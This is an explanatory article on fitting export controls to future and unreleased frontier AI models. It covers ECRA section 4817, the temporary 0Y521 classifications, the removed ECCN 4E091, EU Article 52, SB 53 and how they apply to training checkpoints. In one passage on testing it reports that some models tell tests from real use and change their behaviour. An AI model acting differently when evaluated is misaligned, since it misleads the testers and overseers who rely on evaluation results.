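# Export controls on unreleased and future AI models

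## How export controls work and why unbuilt AI models are hard to fit into them

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments apply them to weapons and to dual-use items, meaning civilian products that also have military uses, such as precision machine tools and advanced computer chips. Since January 2025 the United States has tried to bring AI models under these laws, and in October 2026 China published a draft that would do the same. AI models are hard to fit into these laws largely because of timing. Export controls developed around products that an official can describe in a list, but the AI models that worry officials most are often ones that no company has trained yet, or that a company has trained but not released.

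The main US statute on dual-use items is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules under it, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

### A lathe and its license

According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, an exporter's obligations depend on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they are involved in, such as financing a weapons project. Here, "what the item is" means its place on the Commerce Control List, where every entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN).

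The most precise lathes fall under ECCN 2B001. BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains the code. The 2 stands for materials processing, the B for test, inspection and production equipment, and the first 0 for national security as the leading reason for control. The entry consists mostly of numbers. The August 2026 text of eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* applies it to a turning machine that can coordinate two or more axes at once and has a "unidirectional positioning repeatability" of 0.9 micrometres or better on an axis with less than a metre of travel. Repeatability is how closely the tool returns to the same spot when it approaches from the same side, and 0.9 micrometres is roughly a hundredth of the width of a human hair.

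The list also specifies how to measure this. A builder can test each axis of five machines of one model under an international standard (ISO 230-2:2014), average the results, and use that average for every machine of the model. If the figure misses the limit by no more than 0.7 micrometres, the builder is supposed to reconfirm it every eighteen months.

Suppose a factory in Ohio makes a lathe that repeats to 0.8 micrometres, and a buyer in Chad wants one. The entry for 2B001 points to certain columns of the Country Chart, a table with a row for each country and a column for each type of control. One of the columns for this lathe is "NS Column 2", and BIS notes in a worked example that Chad has an X there. So the factory needs a license, BIS's permission for the transaction, unless an exception applies. The entry rules out two common exceptions, including one for low-value shipments.

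A lathe with a repeatability of only 1.5 micrometres would fall outside 2B001. It might still come under a neighbouring entry, 2B201, which uses an older measure of accuracy and exists for nuclear nonproliferation. An item that fits no entry gets the label EAR99 and usually ships without a license. The factory still has to check its customer, because the restrictions on end users (whoever finally receives the item) and end uses (what they do with it) also apply to EAR99 items.

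The company exporting the lathe classifies it, without BIS inspecting it first. This step is known as self-classification, and BIS's *Classify your item* notes that it takes a technical understanding of the item. A company in doubt can request an official classification, which BIS must then provide. But the company remains responsible, and misclassifying a lathe that needs a license does not excuse exporting it without one.

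Under the definitions that BIS applies, an export can be a physical shipment or any other transmission out of the United States, so sending a file to Toronto can be an export. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export."

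### The life of a frontier model

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. The model learns these weights in training, and anyone who has them can run it. A frontier model is among the most capable of its time. It is planned, trained, tested and then released, and people learn what it can do late and unevenly, both during these stages and after release.

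At the planning stage, the developer has a design, a stock of data and a budget of training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten such as 10^26. The developer can calculate this number in advance from the size of the model and the amount of data, but can only forecast what the model will be able to do.

In pretraining, the next stage, the model learns to predict text. The developer saves copies of the weights along the way, and each of these checkpoints is a working model of a sort, so the developer has something to export well before training ends. The main measure of progress at this stage is pretraining loss, which is how badly the model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), writing as chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss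 can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pretraining loss does not depend on the stage that follows.

That later stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Much of a model's skill at code and science comes from this stage, and loss can be a poor guide to ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's data, reports that three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than OpenAI's o3, about 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Loss is unlikely to predict one narrow and dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks, any better than it predicts overall ability.

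Training compute is also a loose guide to capability, because a model trained with relatively little of it can still be strong. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer, and that people tend to overestimate the figure. His statement appears in a Chinese press report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a note on the forum LessWrong, that the count includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov cautions in a reply that "most" leaves room for the very strongest models to have used more.

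Once a model works, the developer's staff usually start using it before anyone outside does. 机器之心 describes three such models in Anthropic's charts, from August, September and November 2026, none of them public by early December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Staff may know a model rather well by this stage, but Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that people outside AI laboratories depend on what the laboratories choose to publish.

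Formal testing gives the first direct evidence of dangerous abilities. Testers set the model tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, since a better prompt or more attempts might have worked. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* includes the International AI Safety Report's finding that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Results on one task also don't carry over neatly to others. The heise article *AI Safety Report 2026* relays that models which excel at complex problems can fail at counting objects.

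Many developers then give the model to a small group of chosen customers. OpenAI reportedly did this with GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the government's request, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. More people try more things, and the developer learns from what they find. The number of people probing the model jumps again at public release.

A developer can release a model as closed-weight, keeping the file and letting people use the model over a network, or as open-weight, letting anyone download the file. The regulations exclude most software that is already publicly available, so once a developer has published the weights, there is normally little left to license, and no practical way to get the copies back.

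A model can become more capable after its release. The second International AI Safety Report, as quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks. Developers do much of this before release, but they and anyone who has downloaded the weights can do more later. Users may also get more out of a model without changing its weights, by connecting it to other software or writing better instructions.

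### Where the list breaks down

A rule's scope test is the condition that decides whether the rule covers a given item. For the lathe, the scope test compares a measurement against a limit. This works because the factory can take the measurement before the lathe ships, two competent testers will get about the same figure, and the figure changes little after the sale. Where drift could matter, the eighteen-month recheck addresses it.

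A control on AI models might replace "0.9 micrometres or better" with "able to find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help". That ability cannot be measured while the model is only a plan. Once the model exists, a test can show that it has at least a certain level of skill, but not that it has no more. After release, further training, new tools or a clever prompt can raise that known minimum, even if the developer ships nothing new.

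Self-classification makes this worse. A developer might test a model for the ability in March, find nothing, and copy the weights to a data centre in Dublin. In May an outside researcher might get the model to show the ability. If the rule covers any model that has the ability, the March copy needed a license, and the developer's honest mistake is no excuse. If it covers only models that show the ability on a particular test, the developer has complied, but so has every exporter whose dangerous model passes. A drafter has to choose between a rule that is hard on careful companies and one that is only as good as its test.

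BIS can act quickly on an item that has no entry yet by placing it in a temporary series of ECCNs, known as 0Y521, while it works out a permanent one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could use this series for AI models once it has identified the technical parameters that worry it. The series speeds up the procedure, but BIS must still describe the item, which is difficult for a model that hasn't been built.

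Drafters have therefore looked for substitutes for measuring a model's ability directly. Training compute is attractive because it can be known before the model exists, though it tracks ability only roughly. Naming a particular model in the rule avoids the measurement problem, but drafters can't do this until the model exists.

### Future, unreleased and withdrawn models

Discussions often conflate three situations. One is the future model, which nobody has trained when the government writes the rule. It has no weights to test or steal, so the rule can only describe a class of models and apply once one exists.

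An unreleased model has been fully or partly trained, but the public cannot use it. Anthropic's three internal models were unreleased in early December 2026. The developer of such a model can test it, and officials can ask for the results. Copying its weights to a server abroad would be an export. Usually, nobody outside the company knows anything about the model.

The third situation is a released model that its developer later withdraws, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. In June 2026, days after the model's public release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving foreign persons access to it. According to public reporting that Mayer Brown summarises, researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the model off for everybody.

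This episode is weak evidence that export law can already reach models before release, though people sometimes cite it as proof. When the department acted on Fable 5, it knew the model's name, its maker and a specific complaint about what it could do. It would have had none of this information for a future model. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version that Anthropic had held back from the general public, as HSF Kramer describes, so it has some bearing on unreleased models. But switching a model off stops its use only when the developer has kept the weights, which is not the case for an open-weight model.

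A single model can pass through all three situations in about a year, and a rule written when the model was only planned has to make sense in each of them.

### Main events, 2018 to 2026

- **August 2018:** ECRA becomes law and gives dual-use export controls a permanent statutory basis.
- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which creates an ECCN, 4E091, for the weights of certain AI models.
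- **June 2, 2026:** The White House issues Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary government review of some frontier models before release.
- **June 12, 2026:** The Commerce Department tells Anthropic by letter that its Mythos and Fable models now need an export license, a requirement that the department lifts on June 30.
- **October 2026:** China publishes a draft technology catalogue that would place some AI models under its export controls.
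- **November 19, 2026:** A new BIS rule removes ECCN 4E091, which, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts, belonged to a rule that BIS had declined to enforce since May 2025.

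## The legal power to control something that does not yet exist

ECRA, which Congress passed in 2018, includes a provision for technology too new to be on the Commerce Control List. The provision is section 4817 in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, but lawyers often call it section 1758, its number in the original Act. It covers "emerging and foundational technologies". Congress set out a procedure for deciding which technologies qualify, but did not define "emerging" or "foundational". Unlike earlier export control statutes, ECRA has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

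### Section 4817 step by step

The President must lead "a regular, ongoing interagency process" in which the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments, among others, identify technologies for control. A technology qualifies if it is essential to national security and does not already fall under certain older controls, such as those on arms and nuclear equipment. Officials draw on public and classified information, findings from government reviews of foreign investments, and the Commerce Department's advisory committees.

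Officials also have to weigh how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would keep it from spreading abroad. They can start with foreign manufacturers' catalogues when the technology is a lathe, but they have to forecast all three factors for a model that nobody has trained.

*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) applies these factors to AI and argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that agencies have imposed few of them for this reason. The argument is strong for methods and code that anyone can download, but weaker for closed-weight models, at least until a foreign company trains something similar.

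The process must include a period for public notice and comment, which works for a broad class of technology. But if the notice concerns an unreleased model, making it detailed enough to comment on could reveal what the developer has.

Once the agencies have identified a technology, the Secretary of Commerce "shall establish appropriate controls" on its export. The Secretary decides how strict to be after considering who might use the technology and for what. At a minimum, the Secretary must require a license for exports to countries under a US embargo, including those under only an arms embargo, such as China. Congress also let the Secretary exempt certain transactions, such as the sale of a finished item that the company generally makes available to its customers. This exemption might cover a chatbot open to any subscriber, but it would not cover an unreleased model.

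Paragraph (b)(1) also lets the Secretary use interim controls, for example by "informing a person that a license is required for export". The government can therefore act by letter before it has written a regulation, and the Commerce Department relied on this paragraph against Anthropic in June 2026. But the paragraph covers only "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Read literally, it lets the Secretary act before there is a regulation, but only after the technology has gone through the identification process, with its three factors and comment period. A government lawyer could object that an interim power is of little use if a long process has to come first, but interim controls would still cover the time it takes to draft a detailed regulation after the agencies have identified the technology.

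ECRA's definition of "technology" is also hard to apply to general-purpose AI models. As Mayer Brown explains, it includes information necessary for the "development, production or use" of something else. A blueprint for a lathe plainly qualifies, but it is harder to say what a general-purpose model is necessary for, and the letter to Anthropic named no such item.

Section 4817 does require the Secretary to look years ahead, by having the Emerging Technology and Research Advisory Committee identify technologies that "may be developed over a period of 5 years or 10 years". At least half of the committee's members should hold security clearances to see classified information. But the committee only advises, and its forecasts do not restrict exports until the agencies identify a technology and the Secretary imposes a control on it.

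A technology is broader than a product, and nothing in section 4817 requires every example of a technology to exist before the agencies identify it. They could identify, for example, AI models that find and exploit software flaws on their own, and a control on that class could then cover models that companies train years later. The difficulty is writing a description that an exporter can check, which is easier for a physical product such as a lathe.

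### What BIS has done since 2018

In November 2018, three months after ECRA became law, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) to ask the public how to define and identify emerging technologies. It listed fourteen broad categories for discussion, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight, but imposed no controls. The AI category had eleven examples, including neural networks, reinforcement learning, natural language processing and "AI cloud technologies". BIS added that it did not want to extend its authority to fundamental research, which is roughly research intended for publication.

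BIS also asked what "stage of development or maturity level" would make a technology worth considering for control. Controlling a technology too early can hamper research before anyone can judge its military value, but if officials wait until that value is obvious, the technology may already be abroad.

The 2018 mandate had little effect at first. The Commerce Department asked for comments on emerging technologies and then on foundational ones, but did not produce the lists that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, expected. *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that the commission criticised the department for not carrying out the mandate.

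According to Cremean, AI controls by late 2025 dealt mainly with hardware, such as data-centre semiconductors, and the few controls on AI software were narrow. These included ECCN 4E091, the model-weight entry that BIS has since removed, and a temporary control from January 2020 on one kind of image-analysis software.

### The temporary classification, 0Y521

BIS imposed the 2020 control through the 0Y521 series of temporary ECCNs. The "Y" stands for a letter that gives the type of item, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. BIS created the series before ECRA, in its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012), and modelled it on the miscellaneous category of the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of military items.

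The Commerce Department can add an item only if the Defense and State Departments agree that it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify a control. BIS conceded that "significant advantage" is open to interpretation, but said it meant to set a fairly high bar. Once an item is added, exporters need a license to send it to any country except Canada, and officials judge each application individually. By default, the only license exception is for the US government's own use.

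An exporter cannot appeal the classification because, according to BIS, it depends on how much the item matters to the United States rather than on its technical characteristics. This approach might suit AI models, since a model's size is a poor indicator of how dangerous it is, but BIS would still need to describe the controlled models in a way that exporters can recognise.

The classification lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, for one year each time, if the United States has proposed a shared control to the relevant multilateral group. That group is often the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about forty states, including Russia, agree by consensus on common control lists. After three years, BIS can continue the control only if its head, the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, determines that doing so is in the U.S. national security or foreign policy interest. If the classification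 expires before BIS gives the item another ECCN, the item becomes EAR99.

Industry complained that controls could arrive with very little warning for companies that had spent heavily on an invention. *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs*, by the law firm Arent Fox, objected that BIS could "park" a new technology under a 0Y521 ECCN for up to three years while it decided what to do. BIS had pointed out that its technical advisory committees, which include people from industry, would review each addition in draft. That review gives some protection to companies represented on the committees, but little to a start-up unaware of them.

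In the 2012 rule, BIS also responded to a commenter who asked whether exporters must tell BIS when they invent something that might belong in the series. BIS answered that they need not, because identifying such items is the government's job. A control begins only when BIS publishes a description of the item, and until then an item that no other entry covers is EAR99. A developer could therefore finish a new model that might belong in the series and send its weights to an ordinary foreign customer the next day, provided that no existing entry, end-use restriction or letter applies.

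### Geospatial software, 2020 to 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) took effect on January 6, 2020, the day of its publication, and BIS accepted comments until March. The entry covered software for training a neural network to find objects, such as vehicles or houses, in images of the Earth's surface and in point clouds, which are three-dimensional maps made of data points. To fall under it, a program had to do all of the following:

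- give the user a graphical interface for marking examples of the object;
- even out differences in scale, colour and rotation among the examples that show it;
- train the network on the marked examples;
- find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern.

A programmer can check each of these by looking at what the software does, much as the lathe maker can check repeatability, without judging how good the resulting network will be. The entry also mainly targeted the tool that trains a network, so BIS had found a way to reach future models without describing them.

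That approach would be hard to repeat for frontier models. The 2020 software had a narrow purpose, but the software that trains a general-purpose model is much the same whether the model turns out harmless or dangerous. Even the narrow entry drew complaints from the Internet Association (2020), a trade group, which said that it covered widely available machine learning applications with no connection to national security. The requirement that a program do all four things weakens this objection, since a developer could escape the control by leaving out the graphical interface. But most of the steps are individually ordinary in computer vision.

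It is also unclear how far the rule relied on section 4817. At the time, Hogan Lovells' *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) said the rule did not appear to be directly tied to the Bureau of Industry and Security's work on emerging technologies. But the bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) described the control as consistent with that section.

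The United States proposed a shared control to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year. The group did not formally convene in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its limited discussions in 2021 left too little time for the proposal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used both of its one-year extensions, which kept the U.S. control in place until January 6, 2023. The January 2025 version of BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the official table of 0Y521 items, still gave that date and listed no further extension, so the software appears to have become EAR99. The only other item in the table was an epoxy that hides components from X-ray imaging, and its one-year control period had ended in 2016.

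### Could 0Y521 hold a frontier model?

Mayer Brown sees a possible benefit in using the series for frontier models. Every developer would learn from a published entry which thresholds worry the government, while only the company that receives a letter learns this from it.

An entry can identify an item by a product's model number or by a broader description that need not be specific to one company. BIS could presumably list an AI model by name, as it would a piece of equipment. But listing an unreleased model would reveal publicly that it exists and that three government departments think it important. The listing would also not cover the next model, and developers can release several in the year that a classification lasts.

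A broader description could cover models that developers finish while the entry is in force. BIS would then have to choose a threshold, and the high standard it set in 2012 makes that difficult. Agencies can judge whether a particular epoxy gives the United States a significant advantage, but they would have to guess about a class of models that nobody has trained. A threshold that seems high in January may cover ordinary models by December, and sending those models almost anywhere would then require a license.

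The time limits help somewhat, because an outdated entry lapses unless BIS acts to keep it. They also make the control depend on diplomacy, because BIS cannot ordinarily extend an entry beyond its first year unless the United States has proposed that other countries share the control.

### Older controls on things not yet made

Governments controlled unfinished and unbuilt things long before AI. US law does so for product designs, military research and nuclear weapons, and in each case it defines what is covered without measuring a finished product.

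Many entries on the Commerce Control List cover technology for the "development" of a listed item as well as the item itself. BIS defines development as relating to "all stages prior to serial production", such as design research, design concepts and prototype testing. The arms regulations use almost the same words in eCFR's *Development, production, and related terms; Basic and applied research*. If the Ohio factory has only drawings for its 0.8-micrometre lathe, the parts of those drawings that make such precision possible are already controlled technology, and emailing them to a partner in Chad can require a license before the lathe is built.

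The scope of this control depends on the product the technology is for. The engineers know how precise that product is meant to be because they chose the precision. The control applies to drawings that already exist, even though the lathe has not yet been built.

Before a model exists, its developer has similar material, including training code, a data recipe and a record of which experiments worked. But a control on development technology needs a listed item to refer to, and the Commerce Control List has had no entry for frontier model weights since 4E091 was removed. Even if BIS wrote a new entry, the comparison would be loose. A lathe designer aims for 0.8 micrometres, while a developer aiming for a generally capable model may not know whether it will be good at breaking into networks. "Serial production" also has no clear counterpart, because a developer trains a model once, can then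 copy it at almost no cost, and often keeps changing it after release.

eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* covers some unfinished weapons based on who funds them. It includes "developmental" guns above .50 calibre, and developmental ammunition, if the Department of Defense funds them. The entries exclude items already in production, items the government has determined belong under the EAR, and items the contract identifies as being for both civil and military use. They apply only to contracts or other funding authorisations dated January 23, 2021, or later.

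This solves the problem of controlling an unknown product, because officials can read and date a contract before the gun exists and need not predict how well it will shoot. But there is no such contract when a company pays for its own general-purpose model. Even if the Defense Department funded a model and the list had a similar entry for AI, the contract could describe the model as being for civil and military use, which would put it outside the entry.

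The gun and ammunition categories also cover parts and systems being developed "using classified information". Because this test depends on the information used in development, it could cover a privately funded component. An AI equivalent might cover models trained on classified data, but it would not cover a model trained only on public text and code, however dangerous that model was.

The Atomic Energy Act has the widest reach of these laws. Its category of "Restricted Data" covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on making the nuclear material for them, and on using that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data or otherwise removed it from the category. Under the "born secret" doctrine, this information is secret as soon as someone creates it, even if no official has reviewed it. The definition makes no exception for private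 work, so on the government's reading, a physicist who worked out a new bomb design at home would have created Restricted Data.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) proposes the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research and notes that scientists began the secrecy themselves. Before the United States had a bomb project, the physicist Leo Szilard and others held back results, including a finding that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Withholding a finding can therefore slow a rival, though here it depended on the rival's own mistake.

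The law defines Restricted Data by subject matter, and this is where the comparison with AI is weakest. Most information about designing a nuclear bomb is specific to bombs, but the methods used to build a model that can write malicious code are largely the same as those used to build one that translates recipes, and researchers have already published many of them. A law that made "AI training methods" secret from the moment they were created would cover a great deal of ordinary computer science. A narrower law, such as one on methods for making models better at attacking networks, would not cover skills that appear as a by-product of general training.

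Mark and Scher's proposal is more limited than the nuclear rule, since it would give certain agencies the authority to classify AI research. They believe this would require new legislation from Congress and would meet serious free-speech objections. Section 4817 leaves the President's powers under the Atomic Energy Act unchanged, but does not extend the Act's approach to secrecy to other subjects. Existing US law therefore has no real equivalent of Restricted Data for a privately funded general-purpose model.

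### Standing rules and orders against one model

A government can control a future model by writing a rule in general terms and leaving it in place. ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of any closed-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. Under its terms, a model's weights became a controlled item as soon as training crossed the threshold, even if nobody at BIS had heard of the model. The developer would have known because it could count the operations.

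An order against a particular model, like the one against Fable 5, requires an identifiable model. But officials can base the order on evidence about that model and do not need a numerical threshold that correctly classifies every future model.

A letter to a single developer can also be a standing rule for that company. The Commerce Department might, for example, write to a developer about "any model you train next year that outperforms your current one". Such a letter could come before the model, but somebody would still have to define "outperforms", and the developer would have to apply that definition to models the department had never seen.

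An order against one model also depends on the government learning about it in time. Officials can read about a released model in the news, but they rely on the developer, an employee or an intelligence agency to tell them about an unreleased one. Section 4817 does not require developers to report the models they have trained.

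## Defining the controlled thing: weights, checkpoints, versions and unfinished models

Anyone drafting an export control on AI models has to decide what an exporter may not send abroad without a license. For a lathe, it is the machine itself, but for an AI model it could be the weights, the source code, the know-how behind the training, or the model as a whole. The drafter must also decide when the control begins to apply to a partly trained model, and whether a model is still the same item after its developer has changed it.

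### Four candidates

The EAR sort items into commodities, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations* defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process" on a computer. Technology is information necessary for the development, production, use or upkeep of an item. Commodities are all other articles, materials and supplies.

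Source code easily fits the definition of software, since the code that trains a model and the code that runs it both consist of instructions. But controlling the code alone would achieve little, because a foreign company that obtained it would still have to get the data and chips and train the model.

Weights are harder to classify as software. A weights file contains numbers that a separate program must load and use in calculations. A lawyer could argue that the numbers and the program together form the sequence of instructions that the definition of software requires, because the numbers determine how the program responds to each question. In January 2025, BIS instead classified weights as technology, under entry 4E091 of the control list, where "E" denotes technology.

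Whether weights are classed as technology or software affects a developer's own staff, because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code. Giving a copy of the weights to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco would normally count as an export to Canada if weights are technology, but not if they are software other than source code.

Training know-how, such as the mix of data and the order of the training stages, is the clearest case of technology. But a general control on technology covers only the part "required" for a listed item, which BIS defines as the part "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels". BIS gives the example of a product that is listed if it operates at 400 megahertz or more. If methods A, B and C get a manufacturer to 399 megahertz, and adding D and E gets it to 400, only D and E are "required".

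Suppose the listed item were a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The know-how peculiarly responsible for exceeding that threshold is mostly about scale, such as keeping tens of thousands of chips working together on one run. A method that produced the same abilities with a tenth of the operations would not be "required", because it helps a developer stay under the threshold, yet a foreign rival might want that method most. An entry based on ability could cover the method, but the developer would then have to know which of its many training choices had produced a particular ability, such as attacking networks.

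The broadest option is to control the model as a whole. Mark and Scher distinguish a model's weights from its training algorithms, its inference algorithms (which run the trained model) and the scaffolding around it. A commercial product usually also has filters that block dangerous requests. Mayer Brown notes that if the June 2026 letter to Anthropic controls the model itself, it is the first time the Commerce Department has treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A control this broad might cover remote access, but it would be unclear whether a new filter on the same weights makes a new item.

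Weights are the most practical of the four to control because they are a definite file, the developer can track the copies, and anyone who obtains them can run the model.

### Technology for what?

Information counts as technology only if it is necessary for some other item, and the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic named no such item. The government might argue that the item is working attack code, and that a model that writes it is technology for developing it. But people write attack code without the model, so the model is useful but not necessary. The argument would be stronger for a model that could produce attacks no human team could.

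Government lawyers could also rely on the word "use", arguing that weights are necessary for using the software that runs them. This might bring weights under the EAR generally, but it would not put them on the control list unless the software was itself listed. The argument is weaker still if anybody can download the software, since the regulations exclude most published software.

BIS's definition of technology includes "models" in a list of forms that information can take, alongside diagrams and formulae. Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, long before anyone was drafting rules for systems like Fable 5. Information in any of these forms counts as technology only if it is necessary for some item.

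BIS can avoid much of this dispute by writing an entry for model weights, as it did in 2025. A challenger would then have to argue that weights are neither software nor technology, which is hard. The dispute matters more when the department acts under section 4817 without an entry. That section covers only "technology", so showing that a model is software might not help. However, BIS has described its control on geospatial software as consistent with section 4817, so it seems to read "technology" broadly.

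### When an unfinished model comes into scope

A training run produces a series of checkpoints, and drafters have tried several ways to set when a rule begins to apply. The simplest is to apply it once training crosses a threshold. ECCN 4E091, an export rule of this kind that has since been removed, used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Such a rule does not cover checkpoints saved before training crosses the threshold.

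The European Union's AI Act also takes the developer's expectations into account. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider (roughly, the company that puts a model on the EU market) to notify the Commission within two weeks after a certain requirement "is met or it becomes known that it will be met". The requirement is usually that training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in 4E091. The Act presumes that a model above that level is among the most capable.

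A company can often know before training starts whether a model will pass the threshold. In its non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission reasons that developers allocate computing power in advance, so they should estimate the total before the main pretraining run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week period for notifying the Commission begins. If it is below, the developer must keep monitoring its computing use and notify the Commission if the total is going to pass the threshold. The estimate may be off by up to 30 percent.

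A developer can argue in the same notice that its model will not be among the most advanced. If the developer has no real test scores, the Commission expects it to include forecast scores. The developer's obligations continue while the Commission considers the argument. A regulator may therefore receive a formal prediction of what an untrained model will be able to do, but from a company that has a reason to keep the prediction low.

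Article 52 leads to duties such as assessing risks and protecting the model from theft, but it does not require a license to send weights out of Europe. It also has a gap for unreleased models, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that intends to keep a model for its own staff might therefore never have to notify anyone.

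California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for AI developers, includes a test of intent. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass 10^26 operations. The National Law Review describes the law's coverage in the same terms. Intent counts only once training has begun, so the law does not cover a training run that has been budgeted but not started.

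SB 53 defines a frontier model more narrowly than a frontier developer, as a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. In the first weeks of a large run, a company may therefore be a frontier developer without having a frontier model. Large frontier developers must publish how they protect "unreleased model weights", but the Act defines a model weight as a number in a frontier model, so this requirement may not cover early checkpoints. The Act does not require a license to send weights abroad.

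Developers can easily deny intent, and officials cannot determine it from a model file. US export law already uses development records to address a similar problem. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition of "specially designed", a part or a piece of software can escape some controls if its maker developed it for general use and documents from the time of development show this. BIS mentions design concepts, marketing plans and contracts. For a training run, the equivalents might be the compute budget, training plan and data centre reservation.

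A BIS proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would have required a company to notify BIS every quarter if it "engages in, or plans, within six months, to engage in" a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The notice due on April 15, for example, would have covered plans up to October 15. BIS would then have sent the company questions about cybersecurity, possession of the weights and the results of safety tests, to be answered within thirty days. BIS estimated that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters.

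This proposal was a reporting requirement, not an export rule, although the export control bureau (BIS) wrote it. It was based on an executive order of October 2023 and on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about industries that matter for defence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had made the rule final. The rule would have let officials learn about some unreleased models without relying on leaks or voluntary disclosure.

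The proposal's weakness was that its limit applied to a single "training run", while SB 53 and the EU add up the computing from every stage of a model's training. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations in pretraining and 6 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning could have argued that these were two runs, each under the 10^26 limit, even though the total was above it.

### One run, three checkpoints

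Suppose a developer plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, starting on September 1. It intends to keep the weights closed and to offer the finished model in the EU. It saves checkpoints at 10, 40 and 100 percent of the run (3 × 10^25, 1.2 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations).

| Device | Export rule? | Before training | 10% | 40% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing 10^26 (ECCN 4E091, now removed) | Yes | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
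| Known future crossing of 10^25 (EU Article 52) | No, a notice | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Intent to pass 10^26 (SB 53) | No, a transparency law | Not covered | Developer covered, checkpoint doubtful | Covered | Covered |
| Planned run above 10^26 (2024 BIS proposal, never final) | No, a report | Run reportable by April 15 | Covered as part of the run | Covered as part of the run | Covered as part of the run |

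The training run crosses 10^26 operations a third of the way through. Just before that, under a rule like 4E091, the developer could without a license send a foreign partner a checkpoint trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, if no other control applied. The partner would save a third of the run's cost.

This is less of a loophole than it looks. The checkpoint is probably no more capable than a finished model trained with the same number of operations, and the rule's drafters deliberately left such models uncontrolled. The difference is the plan to train the checkpoint further, which helps the partner only if it has the chips and know-how to do so. A crossing trigger suits a government worried about what the file can do now, but a government worried that a rival will finish the training needs a trigger based on foresight or intent.

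Under an export control based on intent, the 10 percent checkpoint would need a license while the developer planned to finish the run. If the developer cancelled the run at 20 percent, the checkpoint presumably would no longer need one, even though the file had not changed. Another company with an equally capable file would never need a license if it had always meant to stop training at that point.

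The EU's wide coverage in this example comes partly from its lower threshold. At 10^25, a rule that applied only once the threshold was crossed would still cover the 10 percent checkpoint. With a threshold of 10^26, the checkpoint would be covered only because of the words "it becomes known that it will be met".

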